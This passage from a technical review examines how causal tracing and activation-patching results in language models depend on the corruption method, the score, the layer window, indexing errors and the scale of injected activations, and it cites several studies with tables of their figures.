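| Name swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
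| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token has more than four times the effect of the middle ones when the name is swapped and the score is probability, but less effect than they do when noise is added and the score is logit difference. With either corruption, changing the score from probability to logit difference cuts this ratio by more than half. Probability also made the last subject token more prominent in GPT-J. Swapping gives a flatter profile across layers than noise but a sharper one across tokens, so neither corruption is consistently more sensitive.

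Part of this follows from the exponential in the formula for probability, which exaggerates the gap between places with large and moderate effects.

The names task shows that harmful components are easy to miss when effects are measured by probability. Two heads are known to lower the correct name's logit. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. After a swap, the average effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so a harmful head needed an effect of −0.027 or lower to be detected. The correct name's probability was only 0.03, so the head had to lower it almost to zero. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022 and was not detected.

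With noise, the probability of the correct name was 0.13, which leaves more room for harmful heads to lower it. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced all three names in the sentence with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005. They then could not detect either harmful head from the probability, but still could from the logit difference.

Dividing by a tiny probability causes the opposite problem. One score used for arithmetic divides the gain by the correct answer's probability in the corrupted run. This probability is usually tiny after a swap, so small differences between layers turn into an extremely sharp peak.

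After a swap, logit difference is especially prone to false recoveries. The corrupted run confidently predicts the wrong answer, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that merely damages the model tends to lower that answer's logit. This raises the logit difference even if the right answer's logit stays the same.

### A constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask how well a model could perform without the information a component carries. They argue that replacing a component's value can harm performance in two ways. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model respond as if to a different prompt or gives it a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

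In their example, a model receives one of two inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. Normally it assigns the correct label a probability of 1. If the component's information is missing, the model can do no better than assign each label 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead holds its value from the other input, the model assigns the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, so any loss beyond 0.69 is due to spoofing. By this standard, swapping "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum" spoofs the model, even though the new sentence is natural.

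Optimal ablation replaces the component by the constant that harms the model least. For any constant a, let

g(a) = average over prompts of L(output with the component set to a, normal output)

where L measures how far the output has moved from normal. The optimal constant a* is the value of a that makes g(a) as small as possible.

The proof that no comparable replacement does better is short:

1. Take any replacement A that doesn't depend on the prompt. It may be zero, the component's average value, or its value on a randomly chosen prompt.
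2. Because A is independent of the prompt, its average loss is the average of g(A) over the values that A can take.
3. By the definition of a*, each of these values satisfies g(A) ≥ g(a*).
4. An average of numbers that are all at least g(a*) can't be smaller than g(a*).

Step 2 of the proof fails for noise and name swaps. A noisy embedding depends on the original one, and so does a replacement name chosen to match the original in type and length. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the constant does less damage than either method.

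Li and Janson approximated the optimal constants by gradient descent and tested single attention heads and MLP layers on the names task. For the median component, the optimal constant caused only 33.0% as much loss as the component's average value, and 11.1% as much as zero. All these replacements delete the same information, so the excess loss is due to spoofing. Even an average value can therefore add considerable loss of its own, presumably because the later layers don't respond linearly to it.

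### The constant applied to factual recall

Li and Janson then repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL with a trained constant in place of the subject's embeddings. They trained the constant on 60% of the prompts and compared it with noise on the other 40%. On those test prompts, the correct answer's average probability was 30.6% in clean runs, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant.

The constant thus did more damage than noise. One likely reason is that noise leaves some information about the name. Another is that Li and Janson trained the constant to minimize the loss after a patch, not to limit the damage in the corrupted run. This gives each patched component the best chance of restoring the answer.

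The table shows recovered fractions for windows of five layers. If a patch raises the probability of an answer above its clean value, Li and Janson don't count the excess, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Meng and colleagues.

| Clean outputs restored | Noise | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Attention at the last token of the prompt, best window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Attention at the same token, average for windows centred on layers 15–23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |
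| MLP at all subject tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| MLP at the last subject token only | 19.3% | 11.1% |

The constant separates the attention layers much more clearly than noise does. The best window, layers 30 to 34, recovers twice as much as the best window under noise, while windows in the middle of the model recover almost nothing. Li and Janson trained the constant in a way that favours high recovery everywhere, which could explain part of the higher peak but not the lower values elsewhere. With the constant, even restoring a single attention layer (30, 32 or 34) recovers more than 8%.

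The MLP results support a single definite site less well. Under noise, restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token alone recovers 57% as much as restoring them at all subject tokens. With the constant, that share falls to 32%, although the recovery from restoring all subject tokens hardly changes. Li and Janson take this as some evidence against the claim that the last subject token is a uniquely important early site. The drop is less of a problem for the looser version of the claim, which allows for an earlier token in names such as "Mitsubishi Electric".

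Li and Janson plot error bars of two standard errors in each direction, treating the recovered fraction as a ratio of two averages and allowing for the correlation between them. The bars cover the uncertainty from testing a limited number of prompts, but not the possibility that another training run would find a different constant.

A trained constant might also make the model use a mechanism it doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks. As a check, they selected random sets of connections in GPT-2 small and trained constants for all the others. On the names task, these random circuits had an average loss of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for the circuit their search found. The constants evidently can't make arbitrary parts of the model perform the task, though this check didn't involve factual recall.

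### When an unnatural activation misleads

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* argues that an activation outside the model's normal range isn't necessarily a problem. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 to that input doesn't change the result. Whether other changes do harm depends on whether the experiment is meant to show that the model can use a certain pathway or that it normally does.

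To show how a patch can activate a hidden pathway, the paper uses a network of three units that read a vector of four numbers, h₁ to h₄:

- Unit 1 computes 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5.
- Unit 2 computes h₂ − 0.5.
- Unit 3 computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄.

Each unit outputs its result if that result is positive, and 0 otherwise. The network's answer is A if the outputs add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. To change the answer from B to A, the experimenter adds the average A vector minus the average B vector, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

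| Input | Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Both shifted inputs produce the answer A, but the first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. The experiment seems to succeed if we look only at the output. This happens even though the experimenter computed the shift entirely from natural activations.

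Name swapping doesn't fully avoid the problem. The clean and swapped prompts are both natural, but the patched run mixes their activations. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r. Taking the horizontal coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the vertical coordinate from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. The paper proves that such mixing eventually leaves the natural region for almost any shape other than an axis-aligned box. Restoring a whole residual-stream vector avoids mixing within that vector, but later attention layers still combine a clean vector at one token with corrupted vectors at others. The argument for swaps is therefore stronger for the corrupted run than for the patched run.

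Experimenters can at least measure how unusual a patched activation is. The software library *reward-lens* compares the activation's distance from the average with how much activations normally vary in each direction. It classifies a distant activation as harmless if patching it in barely changes the output, and as suspect if the output changes a lot. That rule would be hard to apply to factual recall, since restoring a layer that matters also changes the output a lot. A small effect doesn't prove that a patch is harmless either. In an extended version of the toy network, the shifted input gives the expected answer in one context and an entirely different one in another.

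### What a name swap leaves out

One argument for noise is that swapping names traces only what differs between the two names. Heimersheim and Nanda, who still recommend swaps, give the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a prompt about which country the person leads. Patching then misses components that recognize a political leader or prepare the model to name a country.

The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks in European capitals. If a middle MLP layer adds "landmark" and "Europe" to the residual stream, it adds much the same information when one name replaces the other, so restoring its clean output changes little. Noise destroys this shared information as well, so restoring the layer can have a large effect. Part of the peak near layer 16 may therefore reflect general information about landmarks.

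But shared information can't easily explain the whole gap. A layer that raises the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" equally doesn't change their difference, yet Zhang and Nanda also found a higher peak under noise when they measured the logit difference. To explain that result, shared information would have to act indirectly, for instance by helping later layers select the right attribute. Swapping in names progressively less similar to the original could test this. If shared information matters, the peak should grow as the names have less in common.

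Noise is also selective when it affects only some tokens. In the names task, Zhang and Nanda missed at least two of the three name movers when they corrupted the second "John" with either noise or a swap. When they corrupted the first mention of each name, almost every combination of corruption and score found all three. They therefore recommend corrupting different tokens where a prompt allows it. They also recommend swaps over noise whenever suitable names are available.

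Recent work mostly follows that advice. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, offers entity swapping for factual recall and filters out pairs whose token counts don't match. It also warns the user if a replacement leaves the answer unchanged, because patching then has no change to trace. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of models that generate mathematical formulas, uses averages and activations from related inputs instead of noise or zeros, which push activations outside the normal range. But the choice still varies. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists the replacement value as one of six choices that define such an experiment, and notes that earlier studies combined them in many ways.

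*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared several replacement activations in a benchmark for methods that locate circuits. One method ranks a model's connections by their estimated importance and keeps the highest-ranked ones. The benchmark measures how far the resulting circuits' behaviour departs from the full model's, with 0 as a perfect score. On the names task in GPT-2 small, the method scored 0.03 with activations from swapped prompts, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimal constants. In Qwen-2.5, the corresponding scores were much closer together, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16.

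This comparison favours swaps, because Mueller and colleagues also used swaps to evaluate the circuits. They also simplified the training of the optimal constants, and none of their tasks required the model to complete an open-ended sentence with a fact about a named entity. But the benchmark includes a model that they trained to use a known circuit, so they could check the ranking against the true connections. On that model, the same method did slightly worse with swaps, ranking a true connection above a false one 73% of the time, compared with 78% with averages and 77% with optimal constants. A more elaborate method that also used swaps reached 81%, the best result for that model, so the method of estimating importance can matter as much as the replacement.

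## How many layers to restore at once

Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs ten layers at a time because restoring one layer's output hardly changed the answer. Restoring several layers together makes an effect easier to detect but harder to trace to a particular layer.

Suppose that only layers 13 and 17 of a model contribute to recalling a fact, and that restoring either one adds 4 to the logit difference while restoring both adds 8. The table shows the gain for each window size and centre layer.

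| Window size | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With a window of five layers, the plot peaks at layer 15, even though that layer contributes nothing. With a window of three, the plot still shows two sites, but each looks three layers wide.

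### Window size in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J with several window sizes. Wider windows gave larger effects but also changed where the effects peaked. Near the first layer, part of a wide window falls outside the model. A window of ten at layer 1 restores only layers 1 to 5, about half as many as the same window at layer 5. This gives layer 5 an advantage over layers 1 to 4 that is unrelated to its own contribution. With narrower windows, a cluster of peaks at layer 5 moved down towards layer 1, and another at layer 24 moved up towards layer 28, the last layer.

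A peak at layer 5 of GPT-J is thus weak evidence unless it also appears with a narrower window. Windows of five and ten layers gave nearly identical results on the study's main question, whether a fact's trace predicts how well an edit works.

Hase and colleagues also looked for facts that depend on only a few layers. Using windows of five layers, they counted a fact as concentrated if no more than three layers besides the peak had at least half the peak's effect, and 74 of the 652 facts qualified. But if the layers' effects are never negative and add up, a fact can qualify only if its peak is among the lowest or highest four layers.

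To see why, take a peak at layer 15, whose window covers layers 13 to 17. The windows centred on layers 11 and 16 cover layers 9 to 13 and 14 to 18, so together they include the whole peak window. At least one of them must therefore reach half the peak's height, unless some layers have negative effects or achieve more together than separately. The same holds for the pairs 12 and 17, 13 and 18, and 14 and 19, so at least four layers besides the peak should reach half its height. The concentrated facts must therefore involve one of those two exceptions or have peaks near the ends of the model.

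### Joint effects and summed effects

Zhang and Nanda compared restoring layers together with restoring them separately in GPT-2 XL. They restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token one layer at a time and added up the gains of neighbouring layers. For a window of five, the value at layer 4 is the sum of the gains from layers 2 to 6. They then compared the highest such sum in the middle of the model with the highest gain from restoring the same number of layers together. As in the original traces, they corrupted the subject with noise and measured probability.

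| Window size | Joint peak divided by summed peak | Summed peak as a share of the joint peak |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 | 71% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 57% |
| 10 | 1.59 | 63% |

Adding up the separate gains of neighbouring layers smooths the plot just as a window does, so smoothing can't explain the difference. The single-layer plot has only a weak peak at layer 15. Restoring a window of layers makes this peak look considerably stronger but doesn't create it, since the gains from restoring layers separately account for more than half of its height at every window size.

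Part of the excess probably comes from measuring probability, which a second patch can raise far more than the first. But Zhang and Nanda typically found a joint peak at least 20% higher across different scores, corruptions and window sizes, so the use of probability is unlikely to explain all of the excess.

They suggest two other explanations. One is that restoring a window of layers blocks corrupted information. If only layer 15 is restored, layer 16 still receives a partly corrupted residual stream and may undo some of the repair. Suppose layer 15's clean output adds 2 to the logit difference but changes layer 16's output in a way that subtracts 1, for a net gain of 1. If restoring layer 16 alone also gains 1, the separate gains sum to 2. Restoring both layers gains 3, because layer 16's output is fixed at its clean value and can no longer offset layer 15's contribution.

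By the same reasoning, the joint effect can be smaller than the sum. If layer 16 responded to the patch by adding 1, the separate gains would be 3 and 1, but the joint gain would still be 3. The sum of 4 counts part of layer 16's contribution twice. Since the measured joint peaks exceed the sums, any double counting in GPT-2 XL must be smaller than the effects that push the joint gain above the sum.

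The other explanation is that several layers together produce something that none of them can produce alone. Suppose layers 14 to 18 each add 1 unit of a signal for "Seattle", and an attention head copies the city to the end of the prompt only if the signal is at least 3 units. The corrupted run has none of this signal. Restoring any single layer adds only 1 unit and leaves the logit difference unchanged, while restoring three of the five raises it by 10.

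| Window size | Sum of single-layer gains | Highest joint gain | Window centres with that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 15 to 17 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 14 to 18 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 12 to 21 |

A researcher who restored only one layer at a time would conclude that none of them matters. With windows of ten, the same researcher would find a broad plateau that includes layers 12 and 21, even though neither contributes anything. (A window of ten centred on layer 12 covers layers 7 to 16.) GPT-2 XL can't be an extreme case of this kind, because its single layers do have some effect.

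An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by restoring one layer while holding the other MLP outputs in the window at their corrupted values. In the example with layers 15 and 16, the separate gains would then be 2 and 1, which add up to the joint gain of 3. In the threshold example, both gains would still be 0.

Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and turning to windows only if the single-layer effects are small. They also advise treating a window's result as a property of the whole window. With a window of ten, for example, a peak "at layer 17" is the effect of restoring ten layers together.

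### When a wider range recovers less

Whether restoring more layers recovers more, as it did in GPT-J, depends on where the activations come from. Vision-language models answer questions about images by passing the processed image to a language model. They often recall facts about a pictured object less well than the language model does when given the object's name. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) found such a gap in 11 of 14 models. They suspected that LLaVA-family models recognise the object only in middle or late layers, after the early MLP layers that would have retrieved the fact.

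To test this, they took three LLaVA models and, for each, 100 questions that it got wrong and its original language model got right. They saved the language model's MLP outputs at the tokens of the name, across a range of layers, and inserted them into the vision-language model at a token position chosen with a gradient-based estimate. With the best range of layers, this corrected 35% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 16% when they chose the position at random.

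In all three models, recovery reached a maximum and then fell as the layer range grew. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the early MLP layers matter most. That is plausible, but recovery may also have fallen because each extra layer added damage as well as information. In causal tracing, the restored outputs come from the same model and prompt. Here they come from a language model whose weights later training has changed, and they overwrite what the vision-language model computed at those positions. The decline alone therefore doesn't show that later layers are irrelevant to recall. The 35% figure is probably a little high, because it comes from the range that performed best.

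### Sets of layers that are not neighbours

A window covers only neighbouring layers. In a 48-layer model, a window of five layers fits in 44 positions, but there are about 1.7 million ways to choose five layers. Hochman and colleagues found that working paths for a fact can skip layers, so the most important layers may not be adjacent.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, search for such sets directly. For each component i, such as an MLP neuron or an attention head, let m_i be 1 if the set includes it and 0 if not. The task is to

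maximise E(m), subject to Σ m_i ≤ S

where S is the largest allowed number of components and E(m) is the average effect of intervening on all the chosen components together. For factual recall, they define the effect as the loss in the correct answer's probability when those components take their values from a run with noise. Unlike a causal trace, the search therefore corrupts components instead of restoring them.

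Trying every set is impossible for thousands of components, so the method lets each m_i take any value between 0 and 1. A component's output becomes

(1 − m_i) × its normal output + m_i × its output in the noisy run

and gradient descent then minimises

1 / (1 + E(m)) + λ₁ Σ m_i + λ₂ Σ m_i(1 − m_i)

The first term shrinks as the joint effect grows. The λ₁ term keeps the set small. The λ₂ term is zero when every m_i is 0 or 1 and largest when they are all 0.5, so it pushes each value towards 0 or 1. All values start at 0.5, and the two penalties increase during the search. The search stops when no more than S components have values above 0.5.

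Yan and colleagues applied this to MLP neurons in two small models, using 200 CounterFact prompts. For comparison, they tested each neuron separately and combined those with the largest individual effects. The table shows their scores for the joint effect.

| Largest share of neurons allowed | DistilGPT2, strongest individually | DistilGPT2, joint search | GPT-2 small, strongest individually | GPT-2 small, joint search |
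|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5.72 | 15.63 | 27.49 | 755.95 |
| 5% | 24.77 | 62.22 | 66.02 | 1,790.33 |
| 10% | 24.99 | 286.34 | 107.60 | 8,376.24 |
| 15% | 22.45 | 1,141.76 | 197.02 | 21,155.90 |

Only the order of these scores is useful. Their size has no clear meaning because they can't be losses in probability, which never exceed 1. The joint search did best in every comparison. In DistilGPT2, raising the limit from 10% to 15% made the set of individually strongest neurons slightly less effective, which could not happen if the effects of helpful neurons added up. At a limit of 10%, the best of 1,000 random sets also did better than the individually strongest neurons in both models. The joint search took about 8 minutes for GPT-2 small, compared with 32 hours for testing every neuron separately.

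The factual experiment selected neurons, so it gives no set of layers to compare with the windows in GPT-2 XL or GPT-J. Yan and colleagues treated whole MLP layers as components in another task, where LLaMA-13B solved problems such as "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =". With a limit of ten components, the search selected MLP layers 5 and 6 and eight attention heads between layers 11 and 21. A window over MLP layers could have covered the two neighbouring layers but none of the heads. In LLaMA-7B, with a limit of 15, the search selected 14 heads and only one MLP layer.

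### When the layer index is wrong

All these methods require each activation to go back into the layer it came from. This is easy to get wrong in code because some software numbers layers from 0 but saves the embedding as entry 0 and the first layer's output as entry 1. The input to layer 10 is then entry 10, and its output is entry 11. Confusing the two shifts the whole curve by one layer.

A larger error can be mistaken for a discovery. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport and appended either a right or a wrong one-token answer to each. He then copied the residual-stream input to one layer from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run. He scored each patch by the recovered fraction, using the correct token's logit.

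In StableLM-2, recovery averaged about 1 at every layer, and 1.38 on one group of questions. Marín attributes these values to an indexing error, not to every layer already containing the answer. StableLM-2's code stores its layers under a different name from the other models' code, so the saved states no longer matched the layers that received them, and vectors from near the end of the model went into every layer. He excluded the model and relied on Mistral 7B, where recovery was small and erratic, and LLaMA-2 13B, where it averaged close to 0. He reads these results as evidence against a single-layer account of recall, though he allows that the patches may have missed a localized mechanism.

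The near-zero result is also doubtful. As Marín describes the experiment, the two runs differ only in their last token. A token can't affect the positions before it, so the vectors at those positions are identical in both runs. Patching in the last token's vector from the run with the right answer makes every vector at that layer match that run, so the later layers must reproduce it exactly. A correct patch would therefore give a recovery of 1 at every layer, including the first.

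A correct patch should show recovery at the first layer, although Marín gives this recovery as one reason for rejecting the StableLM-2 result. The signs of an error in that result are the values above 1 and the wide variation between questions. By the same standard, an average near 0 in LLaMA-2 13B suggests that the patch did not work as intended, so it shouldn't count as evidence that recall is spread over many layers.

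Patching a run with its own activations is a simple check that catches many indexing errors. The researcher saves the vector after layer 10 in the corrupted run, repeats the run with the same noise, and puts the vector back after layer 10. The output should stay the same, apart from rounding. If the vector came from layer 11, the output will usually change. The check needs repeating at every layer and for every model, since the same code may be correct for LLaMA-2 and wrong for StableLM-2. Marín's corrected code prevents these errors by using the same mechanism to save and insert the vectors.

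Patching a run with itself can't show whether the patch was applied, because the output stays the same either way. A second check should therefore use a patch that is known to change the output. For a one-token answer, restoring the clean residual stream at all token positions after any one layer must make the corrupted run produce the clean run's output. A recovered fraction below 1 means there is an error in the procedure.

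Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) used a check of this second kind in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*. Their task, school mathematics questions with typing errors, is quite different from factual recall. They took problems that a model solved when clean but failed when misspelled, inserted the clean states at all layers, and counted how many the model then solved. They call this an identity patch, although it doesn't patch a run with its own activations.

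| Model | Problems solved with clean states at all layers |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | At most 65%, varying with the set-up |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% |

Labiosa and colleagues required 80% before they trusted a model's single-layer results, and three of the six models didn't reach it. One likely reason is that a typo can change the number of tokens in a word, so the clean and misspelled prompts no longer line up. Adding noise to a subject's embeddings doesn't change the number of tokens, so these models wouldn't necessarily fail the same check in a causal trace.

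The check also provides a realistic ceiling for single-layer results. In Qwen2.5-14B, restoring the best single layer, 23, corrected 82.1% of the failed problems, almost as many as restoring all layers at once. Restoring the worst, layer 47, corrected 26.2%, not much more than the 20.5% corrected by inserting random values instead of clean ones.

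## How the scale and source of the injected activation matter

An ordinary patch copies an activation from a run on the same fact without rescaling it. Experimenters can also rescale the activation, take it from a run on another fact or on a sentence that names no entity, or, as a control, insert a random vector of the same length. These variations help explain why a patch works. If a vector from a prompt about another landmark restores "Seattle" as well as the clean vector does, the patch can't have worked by supplying the city.

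### Three ways to change the scale

Let h be the residual-stream vector at the patched token and m the output of one layer there. An experimenter can change the scale by any of three operations:

- Multiplying the whole vector turns h into c·h.
- Multiplying one layer's output turns h + m into h + c·m.
- Adding a fraction of the difference between the runs turns the corrupted vector into h_corrupted + α(h_clean − h_corrupted).

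Setting c or α to 1 gives an ordinary patch. Other values have different effects in the three cases, because multiplying the whole vector changes only its length, while the other operations generally change its direction too.

Length matters little to the next layer, since most current language models normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the standard formula. In its simpler version, RMSNorm, it is

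N(x) = x / √(average of the squared entries of x + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, first subtracts the average entry. Both versions also apply fixed weights.) If ε is negligible and c is positive, multiplying x by c multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by c, so N(c·x) = N(x).

The effect on a patch follows by derivation. It is not an experimental result.

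1. The experimenter inserts c·h. The next layer reads N(c·h) = N(h), so it adds the same update u as it would after an ordinary patch.
2. The residual stream is now c·h + u, which equals c·(h + u/c).
3. The following layer therefore reads N(h + u/c), where after an ordinary patch it would read N(h + u).
4. The same holds for all later updates. Each counts for 1/c of its usual weight relative to h.

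Suppose h = (1, 0) represents the landmark's identity and the next layer adds u = (0, 1), which represents the city. For simplicity, assume normalisation rescales every vector to length 1.

| c | State after the update | What the following layer reads | Angle from h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.1, 1) | (0.10, 1.00) | 84° |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | (0.45, 0.89) | 63° |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | 45° |
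| 2 | (2, 1) | (0.89, 0.45) | 27° |
| 10 | (10, 1) | (1.00, 0.10) | 6° |

With c = 10, the city is only a small part of the input to later layers. As c grows, that input approaches N(h), which is what those layers would receive if the experimenter had locked the token as Hochman and colleagues did. With c = 0.1, the update dominates. The landmark's identity is available to the first layer after the patch, but little of it remains for later layers unless that first layer copies it into its output.

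Multiplying a clean vector by 10 to make its effect easier to see may therefore remove the effect. The model should still produce the answer if the vector already contains the city, but it may not if later layers still have to look the city up, because the scaling reduces their contributions to a tenth of their usual relative weight.

The derivation assumes that each layer normalises its input and adds its output to the unnormalised stream, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes. BERT normalises after the addition, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The derivation also treats each layer as a single step, but if attention adds to the stream before the MLP reads it, the weakening begins within the first layer. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives this as the reason a whole block is not exactly independent of scale. Finally, c must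 be large enough for ε to be negligible.

Some measurements fit the derivation, although none comes from factual recall. The study of looped transformers, which pass their state through the same layers repeatedly, scaled the state and the input down to very small values. Small disturbances grew up to 147-fold over the next eight passes, but the model always returned to its original end state.

Very long vectors also occur naturally. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the vector at the first token of a text grows in length from about 500 to 3,600, mostly in one early layer, and becomes nearly ten times as long as those at other tokens. An update that would turn an ordinary vector by 45° would turn one ten times as long by only 6°. If a prompt begins with a one-token name, copying that name's vector to a later position may therefore insert an unusually long vector there.

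Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant divisor instead of one that depends on the vector's length, which makes a direct test of the derivation possible. The change raised GPT-2 XL's loss on filtered text by only about 0.03. In the altered models, doubling the residual stream also doubles the next layer's input, apart from the fixed terms. The derivation predicts that varying c will have a different effect in the original and altered models, but nobody appears to have tested this on factual recall.

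### Scaling a part instead of the whole

Multiplying one layer's output m by c immediately changes the stream's direction. With h = (1, 0) and m = (0, 1), the next layer reads a vector 45° from h when c = 1, 63° when c = 2 and 84° when c = 10. A large c also weakens later updates, as before, but now the stream is mostly m.

Adding α times the difference between the clean and corrupted vectors can give the same numbers as multiplying m by c. If the corrupted vector is (1, 0) and the clean one is (1, 1), the difference is (0, 1), and α has the same effect as c. The two operations differ when m contains some of the same information in both runs. If m contains "landmark" in both, multiplying m by 3 also triples the "landmark" part, while adding three times the difference leaves that part unchanged.

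Correcting a vector's length doesn't fix a wrong direction. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) took vectors from a small model, translated them with a trained linear map and inserted them into a larger one. The task was to answer questions that require several steps of reasoning from a given text. The translated vectors averaged 0.85 in length, compared with 68.70 for the vectors they replaced.

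| Vector inserted into the larger model | Answers containing the right word or phrase |
|---|---|
| None | 8.84% |
| Its own | 8.84% |
| Translated, original length | 0.25% |
| Translated, corrected length | 0.76% |
| Translated, from another question | 0.59% |
| Random, corrected length | 0.00% |

The translated vectors pointed in nearly the right direction, with an average cosine of 0.97, yet making them about 80 times as long barely helped. The larger model seldom answered correctly in the first place, so the experiment can't be used to rank the failed methods. But inserting the model's own vectors left its accuracy unchanged, so the patching code did not cause the failure.

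As a precaution, researchers often scale the inserted vector to match the norm of the one already present. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), which trains models to interpret activations from other runs, added vectors scaled this way after the second layer. Increasing their strength improved the results only marginally. Earlier work on a similar task found that results were sensitive to strength, but it replaced the token's embedding instead of adding to an activation. The importance of scale may therefore depend on how and where the vector is inserted.

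### Amplifying one neuron

Yona and colleagues changed the scale of a single neuron in Qwen2.5-7B. To test a neuron that seemed to identify Barack Obama, they asked "Who is the spouse of X?" and intervened at the token X:

1. They set the vector at X to an average over many entities. This indicates to the model that X is some entity, but not which one.
2. They then set the chosen neuron to m + α(v − m), where m is its average value and v its value when the prompt names Obama.
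3. They checked whether the first token of the right answer was among the five most likely next tokens.

This test succeeded on 63.3% of 109 questions, all of which the model could answer from the real name. The average vector alone succeeded on 1.8%, no more than another entity's neuron did. The average vector is therefore not enough, but the neuron only has to single out an entity, not create one from nothing.

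For each entity, Yona and colleagues kept the best result from nine values of α between 1 and 200, which made a chance success more likely than with a single value. If each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one of nine would succeed 15% of the time. This is far below the main result of 63.3%, so chance at that rate can't explain it. The success rate for a single fixed α could still be much lower than 63.3%. The experiment used two questions per entity, so the researchers could have chosen α using one question and tested it on the other.

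The scale also affects what a successful patch shows. At α = 1, the neuron takes the value it has when the prompt names the entity. At α = 200, its output may outweigh the rest of the residual stream, so that later layers respond mainly to it. Success at that scale would show that the neuron's output direction can trigger recall of the entity's facts, but not that the neuron does so at its usual strength.

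The method was less successful in most other models. In these models, Yona and colleagues used up to five neurons per entity and again searched over scales. They required the answer's probability to reach at least 30% of its value with the real name, and to exceed by a margin its values with no injection and with the wrong neurons injected. They tested only entities for which reversing the neuron's sign had damaged recall in an earlier check.

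| Model | Entities that passed the earlier check, out of 200 | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The earlier check also depends on scale. Multiplying Obama's neuron by −3 lowered the recall score for Obama from 1 to 0.123 and left the score for Donald Trump at 0.996. Yona and colleagues treat this as evidence that the neuron is necessary for recall. But multiplying by 0 would remove the neuron's signal, while multiplying by −3 reverses the signal and triples its size. Recall might survive the neuron's removal and still fail when its output is reversed.

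### Comparing patches of equal length

One component may restore more than another only because its patch vector has a larger norm. Lu and colleagues checked this for expert 69 in layer 44 of Qwen3, which they had selected for its high average recovery. For each fact, they compared it with the active expert in the same layer whose router weight was closest to its own. They then scaled the larger patch down to the norm of the smaller one and repeated the comparison.

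| Gain in logit difference, 116 facts | Original length | Equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 69 | 0.513 | 0.239 |
| Comparison expert | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| Advantage of expert 69 | 0.459 | 0.188 |

Expert 69's advantage over the comparison expert falls by 59% when their patch vectors have equal length, almost entirely because expert 69 recovers less with a shorter patch. It still recovers nearly five times as much as the comparison expert, so the direction of its patch matters as well as the length.

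In a normal run, the model adds the expert's longer vector, and that length is part of the expert's contribution. The original comparison measures how much each expert supplies, while the equal-length comparison measures how effective its direction is per unit of length. The smaller figure from the equal-length comparison therefore isn't necessarily the better measure of the expert's importance.

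### Amplification in models of different sizes

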